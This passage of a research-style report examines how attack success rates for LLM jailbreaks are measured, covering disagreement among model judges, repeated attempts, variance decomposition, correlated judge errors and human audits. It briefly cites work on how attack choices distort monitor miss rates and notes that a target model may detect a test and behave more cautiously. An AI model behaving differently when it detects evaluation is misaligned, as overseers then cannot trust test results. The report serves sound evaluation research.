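
### Rankings that reverse and rankings that hold

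*MultiBreak*, the collection of multi-turn jailbreaks, compares model judges. The table gives the ASR with a single attempt per prompt. The paper uses the first two judges throughout and adds the last two, which are newer models, as a check.

| Target model | Llama Guard | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3Guard-8B | gpt-oss-safeguard-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 83.3% | 26.6% | 73.5% | 43.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.1% | 48.0% | 75.2% | 42.9% |
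| GPT-4.1-mini | 74.8% | 80.4% | 68.0% | 59.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2% | 63.0% | 58.6% | 48.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 67.7% | 69.6% | 54.7% | 58.6% |

The two newer judges' rates differ by about 30 points on DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B. The judges also rank the models differently. DeepSeek-7B is the most vulnerable of the five models by Llama Guard's labels and the least vulnerable by GPT-4o-mini's. Those two judges put eight of the ten pairs of models in opposite orders, for a tau of −0.6. The two newer judges also disagree on the order of eight pairs.

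Yet Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard produce almost the same ranking, with only one pair reversed, and the same is true of GPT-4o-mini and gpt-oss-safeguard, both from OpenAI. A tester who compared only Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard would have concluded that the ranking was stable.

Which judge agrees more with human labels depends on the model being tested. Llama Guard agreed with people on 77% of DeepSeek-7B's responses, far more than the study's GPT judge, which missed most of the harm. On GPT-4.1-mini's responses, the GPT judge agreed with people more often than Llama Guard, which agreed on 79%. Neither judge's ranking of the five models is safe to use as it stands.

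*MultiBreak* also ranks collections of attacks, and that order looks steadier, though it still changes with the judge. With one attempt, its prompts had a higher ASR than those of four rival collections on every target model, under both original judges. But *MultiBreak* built its collection by keeping prompts that those same judges labelled successful, so the selection produced part of the advantage. Under the newer judges, which played no part in the selection, a rival collection did better on Llama-3.1-8B.

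Results were steadier in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), where GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the same 3,150 responses from Llama-3-8B to harmful requests in ten languages. The shares of responses the two judges graded unsafe differed by about two points, and the judges ranked the languages consistently. In a separate check of 300 responses, GPT-4o's grades differed from people's by 4.6%. The ranking may have held partly because all the responses that both judges graded came from one model, so neither judge could favour one model's style over another's.

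Whether a conclusion survives also depends on the size of the difference. The same researchers trained small models to imitate a larger model's refusals, which unexpectedly made the small models less safe. Gemma-2-2B's jailbreak rate rose from 5.0% to 21.6%, much more than the gap between the judges. Llama-3-8B's rose by only 1.4 points, less than the gap between the judges, and repeated training runs suggested this rise was due to chance. Similarly, in the experiment with 12 wordings, only large differences between models survived.

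### When two success rates can be compared

Even with a perfect judge, two attack success rates (ASRs) may measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The first, conceptual coherence, requires the underlying quantities to be comparable. For example, a higher two-year survival rate on a new treatment than three-year survival rate on an old one doesn't show that the new treatment is better. The second, measurement validity, requires each ASR to measure its underlying quantity accurately.

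One analysis found that a published comparison of two jailbreak methods on Llama 2 13B lacked coherence because the methods were given different numbers of attempts. The comparison reported an attack success rate of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG. The researchers tested GCG with one response per request. For Generation Exploitation, they collected 392 responses per request, under 49 different settings, and judged the one that a scoring model rated most harmful.

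Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much repetition alone could achieve by sending 160 unaltered requests 50 times each to Llama 2 7B, at a setting that makes its responses highly varied. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study that also allowed about 50 attempts, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on the same model, and many of the others stayed below 60%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges, but it suggests that some elaborate jailbreaks work no better than repeating the original request.

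Repeated attempts can also reverse a ranking. If each attempt on a request succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Suppose one system always yields to 20% of requests and never to the rest, while another yields 10% of the time to every request. With one attempt per request, their ASRs are 20% and 10%. With ten attempts, the first system's ASR is still 20% but the second's is 65%, so which system is safer depends on how persistent its attackers are.

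Measurement validity fails if a judge's errors differ between the systems being compared. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often labelled a style of safe response particular to Claude 2.1 as harmful, a mistake they rarely made with other models. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) looked for such effects on a larger scale, labelling about 5.3 million responses with the HarmBench classifier and a StrongREJECT judge. The gap between the two judges' attack success rates varied by up to 24 points between target models, even though the models in that comparison were all derived from Mistral 7B. A constant gap would have affected the rates but not the ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a judge's errors separately for each target system and each type of attack.

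Small technical choices could also lead two laboratories to honestly report very different figures for the same attack on the same model. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama-3.1-8B in several reasonable ways. They varied the template that marks where each turn of a conversation begins, the rules on which characters an attack may contain, and whether the model ran in a compressed form. The ASR ranged from 71% to 85%. It fell to 47% when they left out the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message.

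The way testers produce their attacks can have an even larger effect. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Griffin, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, found that it strongly affected the measured miss rate of a monitor for AI agents. The rate ranged from 0.2% to 23%, according to *AI安全監控評測現盲點 漏報率落差達百倍恐釀防禦假象* (葉, 2026).

### How to check a result

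These findings suggest a procedure for testing whether a conclusion is stable:

1. **Fix the choices in advance.** Before seeing any results, write down the conclusion to be tested and the judges and protocols to be used. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, cites a study of language models as data labellers in which someone who picked the model and prompt to suit a purpose could reverse the direction of 68% of the statistically significant effects.
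2. **Store the responses and regrade them.** Every judge should label the same responses. If the target model answers afresh for each judge, differences between judges get mixed up with random variation in the answers.
3. **Vary one choice at a time.** Change the judge, then the wording of its instructions, then the number of attempts, each time keeping everything else as it was. If two choices both matter, test them in combination as well, since the effect of one may depend on the other.
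4. **Report the spread.** Give the range of ASRs, the pass or fail under each combination, the rank correlation between systems (such as Kendall's tau) and the share of the variation due to each choice.

Changing the judge takes little work because the new judge can grade the existing responses. New attacks or a different system prompt require new responses. Changing the number of attempts only sometimes does. A tester who stores ten responses to each request can calculate both the one-attempt and the ten-attempt ASR from them, if the attack does not depend on earlier answers.

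The list should include only judges that have agreed reasonably well with human labels. Adding a keyword rule known to misread refusals would widen the range without adding any information about the target models.

### A worked example

Suppose three judges grade the same stored responses from two systems, A and B, and the developer's limit is an ASR of 10%.

| | A, one attempt | B, one attempt | A, ten attempts | B, ten attempts |
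|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 12% | 18% | 55% | 50% |
| Judge 2 | 5% | 9% | 30% | 35% |
| Judge 3 | 20% | 27% | 70% | 66% |

With one attempt, A has a lower ASR than B under all three judges. A's ASR ranges from 5% to 20% and B's from 9% to 27%, but this overlap doesn't weaken the ranking. It would matter only if someone compared A's ASR from one judge with B's from another. Whether the systems meet the limit does depend on the judge, since both pass with judge 2 and fail with the other two.

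With ten attempts, by contrast, both systems fail the 10% limit whichever judge the developer uses, but the ranking depends on the judge. A is safer according to judge 2, and B is safer according to judges 1 and 3. A seems to have a small chance of failing on many requests, so repeated attempts raise its ASR faster than B's. False alarms also accumulate over ten attempts and may affect one system more than the other.

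The example shows that A resists single attempts better than B, and that neither system keeps a persistent attacker's success rate below 10%. It does not show which system is safer against a persistent attacker. A 10% limit has no fixed meaning until the developer specifies the judge and the number of attempts.

This assumes the test is large enough to make chance variation negligible. Beyer and colleagues calculate that 75 successes in 150 requests are compatible with a true rate from about 42% to 58%, so detecting a difference of four or five percentage points would require a much larger test.

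### Specification curves

Social scientists face a similar problem, because analysts can reach different results from the same data by making different but defensible choices. In specification-curve analysis, the analyst runs every reasonable combination of choices, plots the results as a curve from lowest to highest, and marks the choices behind each point underneath. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) cites this method and systematically varies the judge in a chatbot test called Arena-Hard.

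In the worked example there are six combinations of judge and number of attempts. Subtracting A's ASR from B's gives the following results in order:

| B's ASR minus A's | Judge | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| −5 points | 1 | ten |
| −4 points | 3 | ten |
| +4 points | 2 | one |
| +5 points | 2 | ten |
| +6 points | 1 | one |
| +7 points | 3 | one |

A is safer in four of the six combinations, and both exceptions involve ten attempts. Adding more judges to the one-attempt test could raise that share without adding any evidence about persistent attackers, so it should not be read as a two-thirds probability that A is safer. If real attackers are likely to try repeatedly, the three one-attempt results have little bearing on the decision, even though all three agree.

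### Which choice causes the variation

A specification curve shows how much the results vary. Generalizability theory estimates how much of that variation comes from each source, such as the raters, the test items and the occasion of the test. Older test theory combined all measurement error into one term. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) traces generalizability theory to work by Cronbach and colleagues in 1972.

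*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) applies the theory to tests that compare AI systems. Leaving out the labels for individual observations, its model of a score is:

X = μ + νₛ + νᵢ + νⱼ + νₛᵢ + νₛⱼ + νᵢⱼ + νₛᵢⱼ + νᵣ

Here μ is the overall average, νₛ is the effect of the system, νᵢ the effect of the test item and νⱼ the effect of the judge. Terms with several subscripts are interactions, such as νₛⱼ, which is a judge's extra strictness or leniency towards one particular system. The last term, νᵣ, is the noise between repeated gradings.

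A ranking can be stable even when the rates are not. In the model, a judge's general strictness, νⱼ, raises or lowers every system's score by the same amount, so it changes absolute rates and verdicts against a limit but cancels out when a tester compares two systems. The interaction between system and judge, νₛⱼ, does not cancel out and can reverse a ranking. Adding test items does not reduce this effect, because a judge that misreads a system's style will misread it on the new items too. Averaging over more judges can reduce it, unless they all misread the system in the same way.

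In the worked example with one attempt, differences in the judges' strictness account for 84% of the variation among the six ASRs, the difference between the systems for 15%, and the interaction for less than 1%. With ten attempts, the interaction accounts for about 2% and the difference between the systems for only 0.2%. The interaction looks small, but it is about eleven times as large as the difference that the test is meant to detect. (Two systems and three judges are far too few for a serious estimate.)

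Messing carried out an analysis of this kind on safety data. Three judges graded 141 responses by four models to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Messing then estimated how much each source contributed to the uncertainty of the average safety score:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Choice of judge | 43.8% |
| Differences between items within a category | 20.8% |
| Judge and item together | 16.7% |
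| Judge and wording together | 12.4% |
| Wording of the judge's instructions | under 0.5% |

The three rows that involve the judge add up to about 73%. Leaving out any one judge kept that share between 68% and 83%. Most of the disagreement was over borderline responses, which made up about 6% of the total.

The last row does not necessarily contradict the experiment in which wording nearly tripled DeepSeek V3's rate. Zhang's main experiment used a single judge, so it could not separate a general effect of wording from an effect on that judge. In Messing's data, wording had little effect on average but affected individual judges differently (the 12.4%). The test material also differed, and Zhang's copyright requests were unusually sensitive.

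Messing's formula for the variance of an estimated rate shows what a larger test can and cannot improve. Its main terms are:

Var = σ²(item)/N + σ²(wording)/V + σ²(judge)/M + σ²(item × judge)/(N × M) + …

N is the number of items, V the number of wordings and M the number of judges. Doubling N halves the first term but leaves the third unchanged. The usual error bars reflect only the first term, so they shrink as the test grows while the error due to the judge stays the same. In Messing's simulations, conventional 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the number of items increased. In the applications to safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

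The formula can also help a tester plan a study. Messing estimated that using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error for the safety data by 49%, at nine times the original cost. Using five wordings and eight repeats with the same three judges would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. Messing therefore recommends starting with a small pilot that combines a broad set of plausible judges with the other choices likely to vary in practice, then spending the budget on whichever of these affects the results most.

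These figures are for the average score over all four target models, so they apply to absolute rates and limits. Ranking the four models would require a separate estimate of how each judge scores each model. This kind of pilot also measures only how much the judges differ. Determining which judge is right requires human labels or test cases with known answers.

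## When do several pieces of evidence count as independent?

Every judge can reach the same wrong verdict because of a shared error, which is a mistake that several methods make for the same reason. Adding another judge guards against one judge's peculiarities, but not against a mistake that the new judge also makes. The usual remedy is triangulation, which means testing one claim with several methods whose likely errors have different causes.

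### Triangulation in psychology and epidemiology

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued that agreement between two very similar methods of psychological testing shows that a measurement is reliable, meaning that it gives consistent results. They took agreement between two very different methods as evidence that it is valid, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to measure. They treated independence as a matter of degree, with reliability at one end and validity at the other. Grading a response twice with the same judge is at the reliability end. Giving the same instructions to a different model is only a little closer to the validity end, and comparing the judge's labels with what real attackers achieved is much closer.

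Campbell and Fiske worried that every score reflects the method as well as the thing it is meant to measure. In a 1934 study that they discuss, schoolchildren rated their classmates on traits such as courtesy and honesty, and a word-association test measured the same traits. The children's ratings for courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings for honesty, but only 0.13 with the test's measure of courtesy (1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none). The children had probably rated their general impression of each classmate.

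A tester can run a similar check on a judge by having the judge and a group of people rate the same responses for harm and for another quality, such as rudeness. If the judge's harm scores follow its own rudeness scores more closely than they follow people's harm ratings, the judge is largely measuring tone. Agreement among several judges about harm would not rule this out, because tone might sway all of them.

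Epidemiologists use triangulation to find out what causes disease. Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, require at least two approaches that address the same question and whose main sources of bias are unrelated. Researchers should name those biases and, where possible, say which way each would push the result. *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* adds that researchers mostly choose complementary approaches in advance, rather than reviewing whatever studies already exist.

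Running several statistical analyses on one dataset is not triangulation by this definition, because the same measurement errors and unrecorded differences between people would bias all of them. Using several judges to grade one set of stored responses has much the same problem. Comparing their grades can show whether a result depends on the judge, but if the prompts were unlike real attacks, that flaw affects every judge's figure.

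Different study designs can share a bias too. Lawlor and colleagues give the example of research into whether LDL cholesterol causes heart disease. One study might be a randomised trial of statins, which lower cholesterol, and another might compare people with and without gene variants that act on the same biological pathway as statins. If that pathway also affects the heart in some other way, researchers will wrongly attribute that effect to LDL cholesterol in both studies. Similarly, a human reviewer and a model judge can make the same mistake if both follow a faulty definition of harm.

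Triangulation works best when the expected biases point in opposite directions. Bowel cancer patients may over-report habits they have heard are risky, so comparing them with healthy people tends to exaggerate a risk. Comparing them with patients who have other cancers tends to understate it, because the same habit may have contributed to those cancers. If both comparisons find a raised risk, bias is a poor explanation. Similarly, a judge known to miss harm tends to understate the attack success rate, so a rate above the release limit is more convincing from that judge than from one known to raise false alarms. The tester has to establish the direction of the judge's error beforehand, on similar material, because that direction can change with the base rate of harmful responses.

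### Why agreement counts as evidence

Suppose the claim is that a system is insecure, and several methods support it. The argument from their agreement has five steps:

1. If the claim is false, every method that supports it has made an error.
2. The methods err for unrelated reasons, so when the claim is false, an error by one does not make an error by another more likely.
3. It is therefore improbable that they would all err together.
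4. If the claim is true, the methods will probably all support it.
5. Their agreement is therefore much more probable if the claim is true than if it is false, which makes it strong evidence.

The second step is to check whether a secure system that wrongly fails one test is unusually likely to fail the other. Two good tests will often agree simply because they are measuring the same system, so agreement alone doesn't show that their errors are related.

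Suppose a test fails 80% of insecure systems and 20% of secure ones. A failure then has a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises a 50% probability that the system is insecure to 80%. If the system also fails a second test with the same error rates and independent errors, the ratio becomes 16 and the probability 94%. If the second test always repeats the result of the first, the probability stays at 80%. In an intermediate case, a secure system that fails the first test has a 60% chance of failing the second, so 12% of secure systems would fail both tests, compared with 4% if the errors were independent. If 64% of insecure systems still fail both, the ratio is about 5.3 and the probability 84%. The second test has then lost most of its benefit, even though the two tests still disagree fairly often.

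The other premises can fail too. Two methods may measure different things, as when one tests single attempts and the other tests weeks of persistent attack. Both methods may also indicate that a system is secure because neither is sensitive enough to detect its weaknesses.

### When more varied evidence confirms less

Philosophers call the view that varied evidence confirms a claim more strongly the variety-of-evidence thesis. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, showed that it has exceptions, and they developed the argument in a book the following year. In their model, an instrument is perfectly reliable with probability r. Otherwise it is a randomiser, which gives a positive report with probability a whatever the truth. Two positive reports from separate instruments confirm a claim more than two from the same instrument only if

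2(1 − r)(1 − a) < 1

Suppose r is 0.3 and a is 0.1, so each instrument is probably a randomiser, but a randomiser rarely gives a positive report. If the reports bear directly on the claim, two positive reports from one instrument have a likelihood ratio of about 44, compared with 28 for one positive report from each of two instruments. A randomiser would give two positive reports only 1% of the time, so the repetition is good evidence that the instrument works. With separate instruments, a positive report from one is weaker evidence that the other works.

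The exception disappears once an instrument is at least 50% likely to be reliable, because (1 − r)(1 − a) is then always below one half. The exception also depends on how an unreliable instrument behaves. Claveau (2013) objected in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* to treating an unreliable instrument as a randomiser. If it is instead biased towards one answer, it will give that answer every time, so a second report from it adds nothing. With the same numbers, the likelihood ratio for two reports from one instrument falls from 44 to about 5, below the 28 for separate instruments.

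Model judges seem to make both random and systematic errors. Some verdicts change when a tester repeats the same run, and repetition helps remove those random errors. But a judge that mistakes harmful fiction for an evasive answer will probably do so again, so running it five times would mostly show that it is consistent.

The thesis can still fail when instruments are biased. In Claveau's model, making two sources slightly more independent can weaken their combined support, but only if each source is at least 82% likely to be unreliable. In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier then found a more troublesome exception. It concerns evidence about different consequences of a claim and can arise even when the sources are probably reliable.

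One of their numerical examples translates easily to a security test. Suppose that insecure systems have a particular weakness 33% of the time and secure ones only 1% of the time. A judge has a 75% chance of being reliable. If it is unreliable, it has a one-in-three chance of reporting every weakness it is asked about, and otherwise it reports none. The probability that the system is insecure starts at 50%, and a report of the weakness raises it to 79%. A second report of the same weakness from the same judge leaves it at 79%. But if the second report is of a different, equally rare weakness, the probability falls to 67%, because two rare weaknesses in one system are less likely than a judge that reports everything.

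The example assumes that an insecure system with one weakness is no more likely to have the other. Poor safety training might well cause both, which would reduce the effect. Still, the example gives a tester reason to suspect a judge that flags every kind of harm it checks for. To test the judge, the tester can include some responses known to be harmless and see whether it flags those too.

Testing different consequences was the better choice in most of the combinations Claveau and Grenier examined, but it confirmed less in 28% of the possible range of values when the reports came from one source, and in 18% when the sources were independent. They conclude that the thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb", so counting kinds of evidence is not enough for an assessor. A tester with one judge of doubtful reliability may gain more from checking it against human labels than from adding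 a second such judge.

### Programs that failed together

Engineers have tested the independence assumption. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system follows the majority of the programs' outputs. This relies on the versions making different mistakes. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), the idea dates from 1978 and has attracted new experiments now that language models have made extra versions easy to write.

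In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a well-tested reference program.

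Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed together, and on two of those, eight did. Given the programs' individual failure rates, if failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on only about 126 inputs.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one programmer overlooked one of the two ways in which three points can form a straight line. The researchers believed that none of the shared faults came from an ambiguity in the specification. The shared faults they had examined by then all involved programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder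 for everyone. Testing may also remove individual slips more easily than common misconceptions.

Either explanation could apply to judges. A response that hides harmful instructions in a story may be hard for any language model to classify. Developers also correct the errors found on standard test sets, so the errors that remain in any company's judge may be ones that those sets rarely expose.

Knight and Leveson's experiment used one small program written by students, and they warned that the result might not extend to other programs. Some proponents of N-version programming disputed their work, as they relate in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They concluded that a system with several versions may be less reliable than a calculation assuming independence predicts, but they did not say that extra versions were useless.

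Proving independence is difficult when failures are rare. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. Suppose two safeguards each miss one attack in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same attack one time in a million. A tester would need many millions of attacks to check that figure, and a hundred attacks with no joint failure would provide almost no evidence for it.

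### Safety arguments with two legs

Assessors of safety-critical software sometimes support a claim with two separate lines of argument, called legs. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) models two legs supporting the claim that a system fails less than once in every 1,000 times it has to act. One leg is a series of tests in which an "oracle" decides whether each output is correct. The other is a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification.

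If each leg alone justifies 90% confidence, multiplying the two 10% doubts to claim 99% is valid only if the doubts are independent. Here both depend on the specification. If it is wrong, the program may provably meet it and still be unsafe. The oracle may also be wrong, because its standard for a correct output is likely to reflect the same specification.

In one reasonably plausible example, adding the second leg cut the remaining doubt to a third of its previous level. This is a useful gain, but much less than the cut to a tenth that multiplying two 10% doubts would suggest. In other cases, a wholly favourable second leg reduced confidence in the claim. Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether this would happen when real experts assess real systems.

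The written definition of a successful attack plays the same role in a security test as the specification does here. Suppose the definition counts only complete instructions for an attack. A model judge and a human reviewer who both apply it faithfully will agree that a system is secure, even if the system regularly supplies the one step an attacker was missing. Asking a security specialist what an attacker could do with the responses, without showing the specialist the definition, is more likely to reveal the problem.

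### Panels of judges

Some testers now take a majority vote from a panel of judges. In *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services*, Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) count a response as a harmful disclosure if at least two of three models label it as one. The judges are a 120-billion-parameter model specialised in safety, a large general model and a smaller, cheaper one. They describe the smallest as an "additional independent signal". In their scoring formula, they also treat agreement between the judges as a sign of confidence and penalise disagreement.

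Using judge models from different developers should remove some errors specific to one model. But all three judges read the same responses and apply the same three labels. In the multi-turn part of the test, the attacking model also receives the judges' feedback and uses it to improve its next prompt. It may therefore find responses that all three judges overrate, and their agreement would then be partly a result of the attack.

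Graders from different developers may still make the same errors. Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard come from different companies, yet they ranked the models in *MultiBreak* almost identically.

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, the audit of judges on responses that another judge had already flagged, tested whether agreement predicts accuracy. It defines a concordance score for each response:

S = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

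Here p is the share of judges that label the response harmful, and H is the entropy, a measure of how divided they are. With four judges, a unanimous verdict scores 1, a three-to-one split about 0.19 and an even split 0. The researchers averaged the score for each of the 100 harmful requests, compared it with the judges' accuracy on responses to that request, and found no clear relationship. For several requests, the judges were almost unanimous but consistently contradicted the human labels. The averages of the judges' numerical scores also showed no clear correlation with human ratings.

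The audit also selected the responses that every other judge got wrong and checked how the remaining judge did on them. If the errors had been independent, its accuracy would have stayed about the same. For three of the judges, accuracy fell from 51%–59% overall to 17%–30% on these responses. Even when one of the other judges was right, accuracy was only 34%–45%.

Some of that fall may occur simply because all the judges are too lenient. Suppose four judges each catch only 20% of harmful responses but correctly pass 88% of harmless ones. On a set that is half harmful, each is 54% accurate. Even if their errors are unrelated among the harmful responses and among the harmless ones, nearly every response that three of them get wrong will be harmful, and the fourth will classify only about 20% of those correctly. Shared leniency can therefore produce a fall as large as the one in the audit, even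 when no specific responses tend to mislead all the judges.

A majority vote fails in either case, but the remedy depends on the cause. A tester can sometimes correct shared leniency by lowering the judges' thresholds. This probably wouldn't have been enough in the audit, where the judges were also poor at ranking harmful responses above harmless ones. To tell the two causes apart, a tester should compare the judges' errors separately for harmful and harmless responses.

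### Five judges and a majority vote

Suppose five judges are each right about 80% of responses. If their errors are independent, the majority is right whenever at least three of them are, which has a probability of

0.8⁵ + 5(0.8⁴)(0.2) + 10(0.8³)(0.2²) = 0.942

If five judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 94.2% of the time. Now suppose that all five are wrong on the same 15% of responses, perhaps because none of them understands a certain style of writing. To be 80% accurate overall, each judge must then be right on about 94.1% of the remaining responses. If their errors on those are independent, the majority is right on 99.8% of them, which gives an overall accuracy of 0.85 × 0.998, or about 84.8%. Adding more judges that fail on the same 15% cannot raise the overall accuracy above 85%.

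The accuracy of the vote is only part of the damage. Shared errors also change what a unanimous verdict means:

| | Independent errors | All five fail together on 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the majority | 94.2% | 84.8% |
| Responses with a unanimous verdict | 32.8% | 77.8% |
| Unanimous verdicts that are wrong | 0.1% | 19.3% |
| Split verdicts where the majority is wrong | 8.6% | 0.7% |

A unanimous verdict is almost certainly right when errors are independent, but it is wrong 19.3% of the time when the judges share the blind spot, which is hardly better than one judge's verdict. The panel still looks more trustworthy with the blind spot than without it, because it is unanimous far more often.

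This affects which verdicts people should check. *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (Clegg, Hawkins and Habli, 2025) proposes sending critical cases to a human reviewer when the evaluators disagree. That works well in the left-hand column, where nearly all the majority's mistakes are in split verdicts. In the right-hand column, 99% of the mistakes are in unanimous verdicts, so reviewers who saw only the disagreements would catch almost none of them.

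Real panels probably fall somewhere between the two columns. To find out where, a tester needs human labels for a random sample of responses that includes unanimous verdicts. If five judges are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, all five will be wrong on about one response in 3,000. Finding even a few such cases among 200 responses would be strong evidence that the judges share errors.

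If the correlation between judges' errors is ρ, then n equally accurate judges average out errors about as well as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. In the example with the blind spot, ρ is about 0.71, so the five judges are equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones. A tester might lose very little by replacing two of the five with a different kind of check.

Two collections released with the audit can help in choosing judges. JudgeStressTest contains 971 responses on which at most one of the four judges matched the human label. A candidate judge that does well on it can correct some of the errors the others share, so it may be more useful than one with slightly higher average accuracy. ReliableBench contains only the 41 requests on which judges were most accurate, which raised their average accuracy to 70%. Some of that gain probably comes from choosing the requests and measuring accuracy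 on the same data. A system could also be secure on requests that are easy to judge and weak on the ones left out.

### Causes that the four sources share

Engineers who build critical hardware look for causes that could make redundant parts fail together, and change the design to remove them. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Assessors can likewise look for and remove common causes of failure in the four sources of evidence: automated grading, human review, adversarial testing and deployment telemetry.

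Model judges trained on similar data may mislabel the same responses. Other evidence can share these errors when a model helps produce it, for instance by classifying which attacks succeeded or selecting which conversations an investigator sees. A human reviewer who sees the judge's label before deciding may also follow it.

The rubric, the written instructions for grading, affects everyone who applies it. The choice of prompts and sampled responses also limits every grader, because even a perfect one can grade only what is in the sample. People who re-read the responses a model judge has graded can correct its labels, but they learn nothing about attacks that the test left out.

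The target model may also detect that it is being tested and behave more cautiously than it would in real use. The judges and human reviewers could then all correctly report that its responses were harmless, but their reports would be misleading about the deployed system. Adversarial testing carries the same risk if the attacks look artificial or the test environment differs from the real one.

The table shows where each cause can affect the evidence. It leaves out who employs the assessors, although working for the same employer can also give them the same blind spots.

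| Shared cause | Automated grading | Human review | Adversarial testing | Deployment telemetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar training data | Yes | Only if reviewers see a model's labels | If a model decides which attacks worked | If a model flags the conversations |
| Faulty rubric | Yes | If reviewers follow it | If it defines a successful attack | Affects monitoring flags more than user reports |
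| Prompts unlike real attacks | Yes | If reviewers read responses to those prompts | Less, but testers may start from the same list of goals | No, because users write the prompts |
| Unrepresentative sample of responses | Yes | If reviewers read the same sample | No, because attacks produce new responses | No, but the records have gaps of their own |
| Target model notices the test | Yes | If the responses come from a test | Yes | No, if the records are of real use |

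## What does human review add, and how does it correct a judge's figures?

Human reviewers can catch mistakes shared by a whole panel of model judges. With enough human labels, a tester can also estimate what the attack success rate (ASR) would have been if people had labeled every response. Both uses depend on how the tester chooses responses for review and collects the labels.

### Designing an audit

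The audit behind FAR.AI's leaderboard shows most of the steps. Timm and colleagues gave their labellers a written definition of a successful jailbreak, which required the response to contain specific, usable guidance that served the attacker's original goal. A working password-stealing page did not count if the attacker had asked for a program to knock a website offline. For very technical requests, the response also had to be specific enough for an expert to check, although nobody checked whether it was correct. They also warned the labellers that a response can open with an apology and still deliver the harmful content, or open with "Sure, here's how" and never deliver it.

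Five members of FAR.AI's red team first labelled the same ten examples, compared their answers and refined the instructions. They then divided the 600 responses among themselves, and a second person labelled 20% of them independently. Cohen's kappa between the two sets of labels was 0.80, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

The judge disagreed with the first human labels on 84 responses. Reviewers changed 18 of those labels in a blind second reading, so about a fifth of the judge's apparent errors were human errors. The first labellers had marked five GPT-5.5 responses as successful jailbreaks where the judge had not, and the reviewers found that none of the five was a jailbreak.

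Relabelling the responses on which the judge and people disagreed raised their agreement from 86% to 89%. Rereading only disagreements cannot lower agreement, so a second round should also include a random sample of the responses on which they agreed, to estimate how often the judge and the first labeller made the same mistake.

Labellers also should not know which responses the judge flagged, or they may follow its verdict. The simplest precaution is to shuffle the flagged and passed responses together.

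The audit has to cover the responses that produced the reported figure. Many tests collect several responses to each request and count only the highest-scoring one, which favours responses that the judge overrates. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. A trained classifier counted 40 of 50 attacks on the model Vicuna as successful. The researchers read the 50 selected responses and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English, so at least 21 of the 40 counted successes were translations. A check of responses chosen at random before the selection step could have missed most of these errors.

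### Why people must also read what the judge passed

Reviewing only the responses that a judge flags measures the judge's precision, but not how much harm it missed. The same is true when investigators review only the conversations that a monitor flags in live use. Two of the small general models in Gao's test would have done very well in such a check, although they missed most of the harm.

Suppose a judge grades 10,000 responses and flags 1,200, for a reported ASR of 12%. The tester randomly draws 200 of the flagged responses and 200 of the rest, and people label all 400.

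| | Flagged by the judge | Passed by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Responses in the test | 1,200 | 8,800 |
| Responses people labelled | 200 | 200 |
| Labelled harmful | 124 (62%) | 4 (2%) |
| Implied harmful responses in the test | 744 | 176 |

The audit implies 920 harmful responses, a true rate of 9.2%. The judge flagged 744 of them, so its sensitivity is 81%. Its specificity, calculated the same way, is 95%.

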